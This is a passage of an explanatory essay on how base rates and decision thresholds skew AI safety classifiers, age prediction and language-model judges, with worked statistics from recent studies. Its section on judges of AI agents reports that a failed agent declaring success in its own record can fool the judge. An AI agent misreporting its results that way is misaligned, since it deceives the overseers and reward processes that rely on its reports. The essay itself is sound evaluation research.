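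A change within one of the two kinds does damage that is harder to notice, because the result can look plausible. For example, the figures Islam and colleagues published for their guard model let us calculate what the formula would have estimated on two other datasets, using the model's error rates from WildGuardMix. It gives a harmful share of about 6.5% for ToxicChat, close to the actual 7%, but 78% for AEGIS2.0, where the actual share is 54%. The guard raises many more false alarms on AEGIS2.0 than its WildGuardMix error rates predict, and the formula counts the extra ones as harmful content. An operator who corrected the scores with this estimate would make the guard flag even more.

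Lipton and colleagues suggest a check in which the operator reweights the labelled cases to the estimated mix and compares their content with that of the traffic. If the two still differ by more than chance would explain, the cases within a class have probably changed.

A model that flags the correct number of comments may still flag the wrong ones. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compared language models with reference labels that marked 7.6% of online comments as toxic. Claude Haiku flagged 22% of the comments and Claude Sonnet 27%. The researchers then had models rate comments from 0 to 100 and chose cut-offs at which each model flagged as many comments as the reference labels did. This removed the overall lean but left one against people who address each other directly. Among comments that the reference labels called harmless, every model still flagged those with four or more words such as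 "you" at least three times as often as those with none.

### Whether a lean corrects itself

A detector with a fixed threshold of 0.5 flags every message that scores above it, whether half of the messages are harmful or one in a million. People do adjust to the base rate, though not always helpfully. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to airport baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

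Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. If the volunteers' skill stayed the same, their threshold moved about one standard deviation towards "nothing there". The prior-odds correction would move it in the same direction. This shift reduces the total number of mistakes, but at an airport the number of misses matters far more.

People often neglect a base rate that they have only read about. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) links this neglect to the continuing debate over how useful breast cancer screening is.

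Language models can make the same mistake. In *DIAG* (2026), a model had to work out which of two machines had made a defective part. Machine A made 60% of the parts and had a defect rate of 5%, while machine B made 40% and had a defect rate of 3%. The model ignored the production shares and answered 5/8 (62.5%) for machine A instead of 5/7 (71.4%). The error is small here, but if machine A made only 1% of the parts, the same shortcut would still give 62.5%, and the right answer would be 1.7%. According to a summary of earlier research in *CogBias* (2026), GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. The summary also says that both people and language models do better when the problem gives counts ("10 in 1,000") instead of percentages.

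GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the best current models will almost certainly solve such textbook problems. Solving them doesn't show that a model will use a stated base rate when it judges a text, which *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested directly. Laubrock asked six small open models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The prompt stated that either about 20% or about 80% of the texts came from an AI. Laubrock tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

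Raising the base rate of AI text from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds by 16, so an ideal judge's odds of "AI" should rise 16-fold for every text. Before post-training, the six models' odds rose by a factor of only 1.2 to 4.1 on average. After post-training, five of them overshot, with factors from about 40 to more than 50,000, while OLMo 3 Think stayed at about 3.

Part of the overshoot arises because post-trained models give more extreme probabilities in general. The stated base rate moved each model's scores by 0.9 to 3.3 times their standard deviation across texts before post-training, and by 2.0 to 5.3 times after it. The prompt's wording also had a large effect, as the factor for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B fell from about 42,000 to about 270 when the prompt named the share of human texts first.

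These models had 4 to 12 billion parameters and were mostly poor at the task, so larger ones may behave differently. But given these results, an operator has little reason to expect that adding "only one message in 1,000 is harmful" to a prompt will produce the right correction. A model will keep raising too many false alarms if it underweights the sentence, and may let nearly everything pass if it overweights it. An operator who puts the base rate in the prompt and also corrects the scores by formula risks counting it twice.

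### Systems that return only a verdict

The prior-odds correction needs a score that differs between doubtful and clear cases. If a system answers only "harmful" or "harmless", every flagged message gets the same corrected probability. Suppose the eager detector returns only verdicts and one message in 1,000 is harmful. A flagged message then has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, and an unflagged one about a 0.001% chance. Both are far below 50%, so the corrected verdict is always "harmless". The operator can act on all 190,800 flags in a million messages or on none, but cannot pick out the few thousand most suspicious ones.

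Verdicts are still enough to estimate the base rate, because Black Box Shift Estimation only counts them. They can correct a statistic about the traffic as a whole, such as the rate of misconduct a judge reports, but they cannot show which messages the detector got wrong.

One remedy is to ask the model for a rating, as *"You" Is Not Toxic* does. But this can change more than the threshold. Most of Haiku's improvement came from the new question, which used a different answer format and a different definition of toxicity, and little came from flagging fewer comments.

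An action, such as refusing a request or calling a tool, is harder to turn into a score, and an operator who sees only the actions has no threshold to adjust. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two models with almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, on a test of when to call a software tool. Gemma-2-9B rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases, including many where it should not have.

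Dong and colleagues instead shifted the lean by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations while it runs. On the same test, steering raised one Mistral model's rate of tool calls from 37% to 55% of cases and moved its lean, c, from +0.39 to −0.13. Accuracy fell by about 3 points. They also trained models to imitate their own steered versions, which made the change permanent without a significant loss of skill. Both techniques require access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model do not have.

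## When unequal costs justify a lean

An operator choosing a detector's threshold has to weigh how bad each kind of error is. If a miss is far worse than a false alarm, a lean towards flagging may be the right choice. This is the most serious objection to the claim that a hidden lean does harm, and in principle it is correct.

### The best threshold for given costs

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment although the payment is most likely legitimate. Let p be the probability that a case is harmful, C_miss the cost of letting a harmful case pass, and C_false the cost of flagging a harmless one. If correct decisions cost nothing, flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false and passing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is at least as cheap when

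p ≥ C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag a case when the probability that it is harmful exceeds 50%. If a miss is 100 times as bad, that threshold drops to 1/101, so the operator should flag cases that are up to 99% likely to be harmless.

When correct decisions also have consequences, each cost in the formula becomes the difference between the wrong decision and the right one. In Elkan's example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The best threshold for refusing a payment therefore varies with its size, even within one bank, from 23% for a $50 payment to about 4% for a $1,000 payment.

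The formula needs probabilities that are accurate at the real base rate. In the bell-curve model, the threshold follows directly from the base rate π and the skill d′. At a distance x above the midpoint between the two peaks, the harmful curve is e^(d′x) times as high as the harmless one. Multiplying this by π/(1 − π) gives the odds that a case with that score is harmful. The best threshold is the point c where those odds equal C_false/C_miss:

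c = ln[(1 − π) × C_false / (π × C_miss)] / d′

The table applies this to a classifier with d′ = 3 at a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best lean (c) | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.30 | 21% | 0.007% | 75% |
| 10 | +1.53 | 49% | 0.12% | 29% |
| 100 | +0.77 | 77% | 1.2% | 6% |
| 999 | 0 | 93% | 6.7% | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | −0.77 | 99% | 23% | 0.4% |

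The objection justifies less flagging than one might expect. An operator who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm should accept about 15 false alarms per catch, but the best threshold is still well on the passing side of the midpoint. A lean towards flagging (a negative c) is right only if a miss is worse than 999 false alarms. At a base rate of 8%, the break-even figure is only 11.5, and for many kinds of harm a miss is plausibly worse than that.

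### The price hidden in balanced accuracy

Youden wrote in 1950 that the index J, which determines balanced accuracy, treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that this is true only when half of the population has the disease. The average cost per case is

π × C_miss × (1 − detection rate) + (1 − π) × C_false × false alarm rate

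Balanced accuracy gives the miss rate and the false alarm rate equal weight. The cost formula does the same only if π × C_miss equals (1 − π) × C_false, so that a miss is (1 − π)/π times as costly as a false alarm. That ratio is 3 at a base rate of 25% and 1/3 at 75%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a team that chooses the system with the highest balanced accuracy is treating a miss as 999 times as costly as a false alarm, probably without knowing it.

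If a miss is actually as harmful as 100 false alarms, the eager detector's errors in the million conversations described earlier would be equivalent to 190,810 false alarms. The reluctant detector's errors would be equivalent to 28,990, and having no detector would be equivalent to 100,000. The eager detector would therefore do more harm than having no detector, although both detectors score 90% on a balanced test.

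Smits finds it hard to imagine that an oncologist would judge a missed lung cancer differently in men and women just because the disease is more common in men. But Smits still sees a use for the index when a disease is rare and a positive result only sends someone to a doctor, because a health service then wants a high detection rate. The same argument could apply to an AI system whose flags have equally mild consequences.

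Smits also argues that a decision maker needs only a qualitative idea of which error is more important to avoid. That seems too optimistic when harm is rare. Someone who considers a miss as bad as 10 false alarms and someone who considers it as bad as 10,000 agree that misses are worse, but their best false alarm rates in the table differ by a factor of nearly 200.

A developer can also set the relative costs of misses and false alarms through the training data. Elkan proved that if a learning method flags an example when its probability of being harmful reaches 50%, multiplying the number of harmless training examples by C_false/C_miss gives the right decisions for those costs. So a developer who starts with data in which 1 example in 1,000 is harmful, and discards harmless examples until the two kinds are equal, has treated one miss as being as bad as 999 false alarms. Elkan recommended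 training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards, partly because rebalancing had little effect on what some standard methods of the time learned. Applying the costs separately also lets other people see and dispute them.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit is a measure that states the price openly. It counts the hits and subtracts the false alarms at a chosen exchange rate:

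net benefit = π × detection rate − (1 − π) × false alarm rate × (C_false / C_miss)

*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* gives the example of men whose blood test suggests possible prostate cancer. Of every 100 such men, 25 have a high-grade cancer. Doctors can biopsy all of them, which finds every cancer but causes 75 unnecessary biopsies, or use a further marker to select men for biopsy, which finds 22 of the cancers and causes 50 unnecessary biopsies. If finding a cancer is nine times as important as avoiding an unnecessary biopsy, the net benefit per 100 men is 25 − 75/9 = 16.7 cancers for biopsy in everyone and 22 − 50/9 = 16.4 with the marker. The marker spares about eight men an unnecessary biopsy for each cancer it misses, slightly fewer than the nine needed to make up for missing one.

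At these costs, a biopsy for everyone is the better policy, even though it is the most extreme lean possible. A balanced test would rank it last, because its balanced accuracy is 50% and the marker's is 61%.

People may disagree about the exchange rate, so *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) proposed calculating net benefit over a range of thresholds. The resulting curve shows where a test does better than treating everyone or no one. The table applies this method to the two invented detectors at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, with net benefit in catches per million conversations.

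| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Flag nothing | Reluctant detector | Eager detector | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −189 | −17,991 | −98,900 |
| 100 | 0 | 710 | −908 | −8,990 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 800 | 800 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 809 | 971 | 900 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 810 | 988 | 990 |

The reluctant detector is the best of the four options if a miss is between about 12 and 999 times as bad as a false alarm, and the eager one is best if a miss is between 999 and about 81,000 times as bad. A team can therefore choose without agreeing on an exact ratio, as long as everyone's estimate falls in the same range.

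This decision curve varies the costs and keeps the base rate fixed. Flores and colleagues instead fix the cost ratio and average net benefit over a range of base rates, with limits that experts can supply. They weight the log odds evenly, so in a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half the weight falls below 1 in 1,000. They assume that the operator has corrected the detector's probabilities for each base rate, as described in the previous section. The result is a version of the log score, a standard measure of the quality of probabilities, that leaves out differences between extreme probabilities when those differences would not change a decision at any base rate in the range.

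The area under the ROC curve, a popular measure that combines all thresholds, is also a kind of average over base rates if the scores are calibrated. But Flores and colleagues show that the weights come from each model's own scores, so two models may be judged on different mixes. They illustrate the problem with a score that predicts deaths in hospital. By the area under the curve it worked better for African American patients than for white ones. When they compared the groups at equal death rates, it worked worse for African American patients throughout the range, because its probabilities were badly calibrated for them. (They caution that the public data contain too few patients to generalise from.)

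In a simplified version of their average, which leaves the verdicts of the two invented detectors uncorrected, the choice of detector still depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Averaged over base rates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the reluctant detector does better by the equivalent of about 1,400 catches per million conversations if a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the eager detector does better by about 200. Averaging removes the need to settle on one base rate, but an operator who is unsure of the relative harm by a factor of ten may still not know which detector to choose. Flores and colleagues acknowledge that extending the method to uncertain costs leads to formulas that are hard to interpret.

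### A catastrophic but very rare misuse

The case for flagging seems strongest when a single miss could be a disaster. Suppose that one conversation in 10 million comes from someone trying to cause a catastrophe, and that a miss does as much harm as 100 million wrongful refusals. A classifier with d′ = 3 should have a lean of −0.77. It would catch 99% of these conversations and refuse 23% of harmless ones.

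If those inputs are right, the objection succeeds. But both are guesses, and if a miss does as much harm as one million refusals instead of 100 million, the best false alarm rate drops from 23% to 1.2%. Probably no one could estimate the harm from an unprecedented event to within a factor of 100. A miss also does much less harm on average than a catastrophe, because many people who get past the classifier would fail anyway or could find the same help elsewhere. The harm from refusals may not simply add up, because a service that refuses a quarter of harmless requests will probably lose many of its users, perhaps including the dangerous one, to a competitor with weaker safeguards.

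More skill reduces the conflict. With d′ = 5 and the original costs, the best threshold catches 99.8% of the dangerous conversations and refuses 2.1% of the harmless ones. An operator can also reduce the harm from each flag. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), writes that automated systems will monitor for serious misuse and that the company may send the most critical risks, such as a potential massive cybersecurity incident, to human reviewers. A review does less harm than a refusal, so it justifies a lower threshold if the reviewers have time to look.

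### Reviewers who run out of time

Suppose a service has a million conversations a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and its moderators can check 5,000 flags a day. They receive the flags in no particular order and correctly judge each one they open. The classifier again has d′ = 3.

If the operator sets the threshold as though a miss were as bad as 10 false alarms, the classifier flags about 1,700 conversations. The moderators check them all and catch 486 harmful ones. If the operator treats a miss as being as bad as 100 false alarms, the classifier flags about 12,400 conversations, 768 of them harmful. The moderators get through 40% of them and catch about 310 harmful ones. With the threshold at the midpoint, the classifier flags nearly 68,000 conversations, 933 of them harmful, and the moderators catch about 70.

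The best threshold is the one that produces exactly 5,000 flags, of which about 650 are harmful. Lowering it further adds flags that are less likely to be harmful than the ones they displace, which increases the number of misses. A lower threshold is therefore worse no matter how serious a miss is.

A lean towards flagging does much less damage if the classifier supplies scores and moderators review the highest-scoring conversations first. They then check the same 5,000 conversations whether the classifier flags 5,000 or 50,000. The remaining flags still matter if those users face consequences before review, such as a temporary block. Real moderators also make mistakes, and they may make more when harmful cases are rare in the queue, as the volunteers who searched images for tools did when tools were rare.

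### Treating doubtful users as minors

ChatGPT estimates whether users are under 18 from signals such as the age of the account and the times of day they are active. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a deliberate lean toward the safer experience, which is the default when the company is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. Altman had announced the same rule in 2025 and said it was a worthy trade-off for the privacy that adults lose when they must prove their age. Since August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the system has automatically placed anyone it estimates to be under 18 in a version with stronger restrictions on sexual content, violence and self-harm.

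Adults can undo the mistake by sending a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. After that, OpenAI no longer predicts their age. A false alarm therefore does much less harm, since a verified adult has to correct it only once. In January 2026 OpenAI promised that wrongly placed users would always have a fast and simple way to confirm their age, but its help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* now says that verification is not available to every account. The page does promise verification to adults whom an updated prediction has moved out of the adult version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version, some of whom objected to the selfie more than to the restrictions, including one who said they would rather cancel their subscription.

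About 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. If the total is about 800 million users, as OpenAI's earlier figures imply, roughly one in eight is a minor. A lean towards "minor" is then justified if treating a minor as an adult is more than seven times as bad as treating an adult as a minor. That ratio seems plausible if a misclassified adult can verify their age in a minute, but less plausible if they can't verify it at all.

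It is harder to tell whether the system leans that way. The Decoder reports that it at times classified about 12% of minors as adults, which would be 12 million people. With that miss rate and d′ = 3, a system would lean slightly towards "adult" and misclassify about 3% of adults, or 24 million people. With d′ = 2, it would lean towards "minor" and misclassify about 20% of adults, or more than 140 million. OpenAI's statements on age prediction do not give a false alarm rate for adults, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer. They also cannot infer much about the errors from a rule for doubtful cases without knowing how many cases the system treats as doubtful.

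Another safeguard in the same product may lean in the opposite direction. ChatGPT can alert parents when a linked teenager seems to be in danger. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) describes testers at Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, who posed as teenagers and talked about harming themselves or hiding an eating disorder, in some cases for an hour. No parent received an alert. With only a handful of trials and no false alarm rate, we can't tell whether the system leans towards silence or fails to recognise a crisis. A wrong alert can also do real harm by exposing a teenager's private conversation to a parent, but that risk probably doesn't justify silence after an hour of such talk.

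### Chosen leans and accidental ones

An operator who discovers a lean can easily defend it, because some weighting of misses against false alarms can justify almost any lean. The defence is more convincing if the operator stated beforehand how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, measured both error rates on cases like those in real use, and set the threshold to match. Such an operator also knows to keep the weighting and move the threshold when the base rate changes. For age prediction, OpenAI has publicly chosen the direction of its lean and given its reasons, but it has not published a weighting or the error rate for adults. It may have worked out both privately.

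When nobody has stated a price, one can calculate the price at which a system's present threshold would be the best one:

implied cost of a miss, in false alarms = [(1 − π) / π] × e^(−d′c)

In Hu's study of moderators, swapping the two answer letters reversed Gemma-2-9B's lean on the WildGuard benchmark. At a base rate of 1%, the model's error rates imply that a miss is as bad as about 160 false alarms before the swap and about 34 after it. The model's developers could perhaps defend either ratio, but not a change from one to the other that came from making "flag" option (B).

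## Leans in language models that judge other work

Developers often use language models as judges because checking another model's output by hand is slow and expensive. The judges grade answers as right or wrong, look for errors in proofs and medical notes, and count how often a model breaks a rule. Developers use the verdicts to compare models, decide which to release, and provide rewards in training.

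A faulty output is the positive case here, because faults are what a judge looks for. A judge that leans towards accepting therefore raises few false alarms and misses many faults. (A judge that picks the better of two answers may also favour whichever it reads first.)

### Judges that accept almost everything

In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, about 6,000 items, and found 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

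Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%). In signal detection theory, this gives a skill (d′) of about 1.1, the same as for a judge that accepts 96% of valid items and rejects 25% of invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore seems to have been stricter than the other models without being more skilled.

Suppose a judge with those rates of 96% and 25% grades 2,000 outputs, of which 95% are sound.

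| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 1,900 sound outputs | 1,824 | 76 |
| 100 faulty outputs | 75 | 25 |

The judge classifies 92% of the outputs correctly but accepts three quarters of the faulty ones. If it accepted every output, it would be right 95% of the time. Only 25 of the 101 outputs it rejects are faulty.

The overall pass rate does not reveal the lean either. The judge accepts 1,899 of the 2,000 outputs, or 94.95%, and the true share of sound outputs is 95%. The two figures nearly match by coincidence, because the judge wrongly rejects 76 sound outputs and wrongly accepts 75 faulty ones. A developer who compared only this pass rate with human grading would conclude that the judge works.

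This judge would score only 60.5% on a balanced test set, so the test would show that it performs poorly. With a neutral threshold it would still score only about 70%, so the low score is due partly to its lean and partly to low skill.

Adding more judges does not help much if they all lean the same way. In the study by Jain and colleagues, a majority vote of 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of invalid feedback. Requiring only four votes to reject an item raised this to 30.9%, with 95.5% of valid feedback still accepted. No voting rule could have caught about a quarter of the invalid items, because every judge missed them.

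### Newer judges

The newest models in that study date from 2025. More recent ones vary more in how much they accept. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 888 proofs that language models wrote for university-level problems and mathematicians checked. The last two columns of the table use the formulas of signal detection theory, with invalid proofs as the positive cases, so a positive c means a lean towards accepting.

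| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.1% | 1.43 | +0.09 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 55.2% | 73.4% | 1.50 | +0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 71.5% | 1.53 | +0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 67.2% | 1.49 | +1.05 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 66.0% | 0.82 | +0.03 |

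The first four judges have nearly the same estimated skill, so almost all of the nine-point spread in their balanced accuracy comes from their leans. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same balanced accuracy for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 is more skilled but accepts 62% of invalid proofs, while GPT-5.2 accepts 35% of them and rejects a third of the valid ones.

Kong and colleagues report the harmonic mean of the two rates, on which GPT-5.2 scores 65.9 and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 54.4. This measure penalises a lean more heavily than balanced accuracy does, because it drops when one rate is much lower than the other, but it does not show which way the model leans.

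These error rates probably overstate how often the judges would err on ordinary proofs, because the researchers kept proofs on which a smaller model's repeated verdicts disagreed. Whether a proof counts as valid also depends partly on the marking standard. The experts treated an error as fatal only if it broke the whole argument. In one analysis, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it marked too strictly, such as by treating a conventional omission as a serious gap.

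The researchers also trained a judge of their own, and the mix of training examples shifted its lean. When they added difficult proofs, most of them invalid, the share of invalid proofs it rejected rose from 72.1% to 79.8%, but the share of valid proofs it accepted fell from 66.1% to 56.8%. They then had models repair some of the faulty proofs and added the repaired versions as valid examples. Acceptance of valid proofs rose to 81.4%, and the judge still rejected 77.0% of invalid ones. (The test had only 94 proofs, so these figures are rough.)

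Language models that judge AI agents show a similar tendency to accept. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 27 judges the records of 1,019 attempts by AI agents to carry out tasks on computers and phones. Human annotators had found that 43% of the attempts succeeded. Across all judges, wrongly accepted failures outnumbered wrongly rejected successes by three to one, and by about two to one among the strongest judges. Failures outnumbered successes by only about 1.3 to one, which is too little to explain this imbalance.

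Two of the judges, GPT-5 and Kimi-K2.5, had nearly the same balanced accuracy (87.4% and 87.3%), but GPT-5 accepted 12% of failed attempts and Kimi-K2.5 accepted 21%. If a developer trained a new agent on the accepted attempts, the choice between these two judges would greatly affect how many failures the agent learned from.

The researchers trace the lean to the agents' own accounts of what they did. Removing an agent's written thoughts and actions from the record changed 22.7% of verdicts, while altering the screenshots changed only 5–7%. An agent that failed but ended by declaring success could easily fool a judge. A majority vote of the three best judges was only about one percentage point better than the best single judge, because the judges tended to go wrong on the same attempts.

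Judges can lean either way. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests judges on human rights violations in model responses, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed more violations than they wrongly flagged. Fanar missed between five and twenty violations for every false alarm, depending on the prompt. ChatGPT made more false alarms than misses throughout.

### Leans that come from the prompt

Developers often include a few graded examples in a judge's prompt. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested whether the mix of verdicts in those examples matters. Their judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared answers to questions about videos with reference answers. The researchers kept the answers fixed and changed only the four examples in the prompt. The table shows the results for 200 answers from one dataset, NExT-QA. Human annotators accepted 56.5% of these answers. The balanced accuracies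 were calculated from the published counts.

| Examples marked "accept" | Answers accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 68% |
| 2 of 4, set S4 | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 58% |
| 2 of 4, set S5 | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 65% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 59% |

When three out of four examples were accepted answers, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points higher than the annotators'. On a second dataset, MSVD-QA, it was 19.5 points higher. Examples skewed towards rejection had almost no effect, and the judge's acceptance rate was within 1.5 points of the annotators' on both datasets.

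Balanced accuracy does not reveal this jump. On NExT-QA, the judge accepted 55.5% of the answers with the balanced set S4 and 86% with the accepting set, but its balanced accuracy was 58% and 59%. On MSVD-QA, the same two sets gave 61% and 59%. A developer who compared these prompts by balanced accuracy would have no reason to prefer either, but the one with the accepting set would make the video model look about 30 points better.

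Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards accepting answers, so examples of acceptance reinforce the lean, while examples of rejection must first overcome it. This is doubtful, because with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than the annotators did in three of four comparisons. The study used a single small judge from 2024 and only one set of examples skewed in each direction. The set skewed towards acceptance also had a different mix of question types, although the researchers give good reasons to think that this was not the cause.

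The choice of model and the length of the prompt can also shift a judge's lean while accuracy stays high. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. Replacing one model with another changed accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on average and the leniency rate, as defined in the paper, by 23.2 points. Longer prompts usually made judges stricter, with leniency falling from 81.3% under the basic prompt to 52.4% under a long one. More reasoning effort affected neither accuracy nor leniency.

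A stricter prompt may shift a model's lean without improving its judgment. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports a prompt that brought the share of missed errors close to zero for most models, but cautions that models could get this result by calling most proofs incorrect without reasoning about them.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two items that are identical except for one detail, which makes one of them faulty. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) used pairs of medical notes that differ by a single sentence, with notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. They asked 15 openly available models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, whether each note contained an error. The models saw the notes one at a time, and a pair counted as right only if the model flagged the faulty note and passed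 the correct one.

A model that flags every note gets no pairs right, yet its F1 score on balanced data is 2/3, which looks moderate. A model that guesses by coin toss gets 25% of pairs right, because it has a one-in-two chance on each note. Thirteen of the 15 models averaged less than 25%, even though many had F1 scores above 0.6. On the largest English set, the three models with the highest F1 scores got the fewest pairs right, between 4.5% and 5.9%. One of them, Gemma 3-4B, flagged 94% of faulty notes and 93% of correct ones on average across all four sets.

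But a model can get fewer than 25% of pairs right and still be better than guessing. If it gives both notes in a pair the same verdict, that pair adds equally to its detection rate and its false alarm rate. Only the other pairs affect the difference between the two:

detection rate − false alarm rate = share of pairs right − share of pairs the wrong way round

Flipping a coin for each item gets 25% of pairs right and 25% the wrong way round, a difference of zero. Qwen 3-4B got only 17% right, but its detection rate was about 11 percentage points above its false alarm rate, so it got only about 6% the wrong way round. Its low pair score mostly reflects a strong lean towards flagging. Measured by the difference between pairs right and pairs reversed, most of the 13 models show some skill, but usually not much.

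When a model flagged both notes in a pair, it had often found the right sentence but could not tell whether it was wrong. On the largest English set, the models had quoted the sentence containing the error in about 70% of these cases.

When instructed to answer "no error" if the evidence was unclear, seven models switched from flagging most notes to passing most on at least one dataset. The instruction did little to help the models distinguish notes with errors from those without, and at least 13 of the 15 got fewer than 25% of pairs right with either version of the prompt. GPT-5 mini, a newer commercial model, got 42.3% of pairs right on the largest English set, compared with 24.3% for the best open model.

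### Correcting the pass rate

If a developer knows a judge's error rates, it is possible to correct the pass rate it reports. Let θ be the true share of sound outputs, q₁ the share of sound outputs that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of faulty outputs that it rejects. Written for acceptances, the earlier formula for the rate a judge reports becomes

measured pass rate p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

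*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured pass rate is too high when the true rate θ is below (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁) and too low when θ is above it. For a judge with q₁ = 96% and q₀ = 25%, the crossing point is 94.9%, which is why the pass rate in the earlier example was almost exactly right. If only 60% of a model's outputs were sound, the same judge would give it a pass rate of 87.6%.

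In 1978 Rogan and Gladen solved this equation for θ, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The denominator is Youden's index, J. This is the same calculation as Black Box Shift Estimation with two kinds of case, except that it counts acceptances instead of flags. If the judge above accepts 94.4% of cases, the corrected pass rate is (0.944 + 0.25 − 1)/0.21, or 92.4%.

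The correction also magnifies uncertainty. If the judge grades n outputs, and people have labelled m₁ sound outputs and m₀ faulty ones to measure its error rates, the variance of the corrected rate is about

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

For this judge J is 0.21, so the correction makes any error in p almost five times as large. With 100 labelled outputs of each kind, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of outputs. If the developer ignored the judge and had people grade 200 randomly chosen outputs instead, the standard error would be about 2 points.

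Most of the uncertainty here comes from q₁, because most outputs are sound. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend a small pilot sample to decide how many labels of each kind to collect. In this example the best split would have about 170 sound outputs and 30 faulty ones, but the standard error would still be about 7 points.

The correction is more worthwhile when the judge is more accurate. In one example, with q₁ = 90%, q₀ = 70% and a measured pass rate of 30%, about 200 labels are enough for a 95% confidence interval less than 10 points wide. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges tested was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

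The Rogan–Gladen formula stays valid when the mix of sound and faulty outputs changes (label shift), whereas prediction-powered inference, a popular alternative, can become biased. Prediction-powered inference adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts in the labelled set to the judge's pass rate on the new outputs, and that average depends on the mix.

Jain and colleagues jointly estimated the quality of all 14 models and the error rates of all 14 judges, using human labels for a few of the models. With labels for five models, the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the best voting rule. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and can let them differ between groups of outputs.

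### Choosing a judge to compare models

A developer who only wants to know which of two models breaks a rule more often may not need to correct for the judge's lean, because it cancels in the comparison. The measured gap is J times the true gap, and a larger measured gap is generally easier to tell from chance. Collot and colleagues therefore recommend the judge with the highest J, which also has the highest balanced accuracy.

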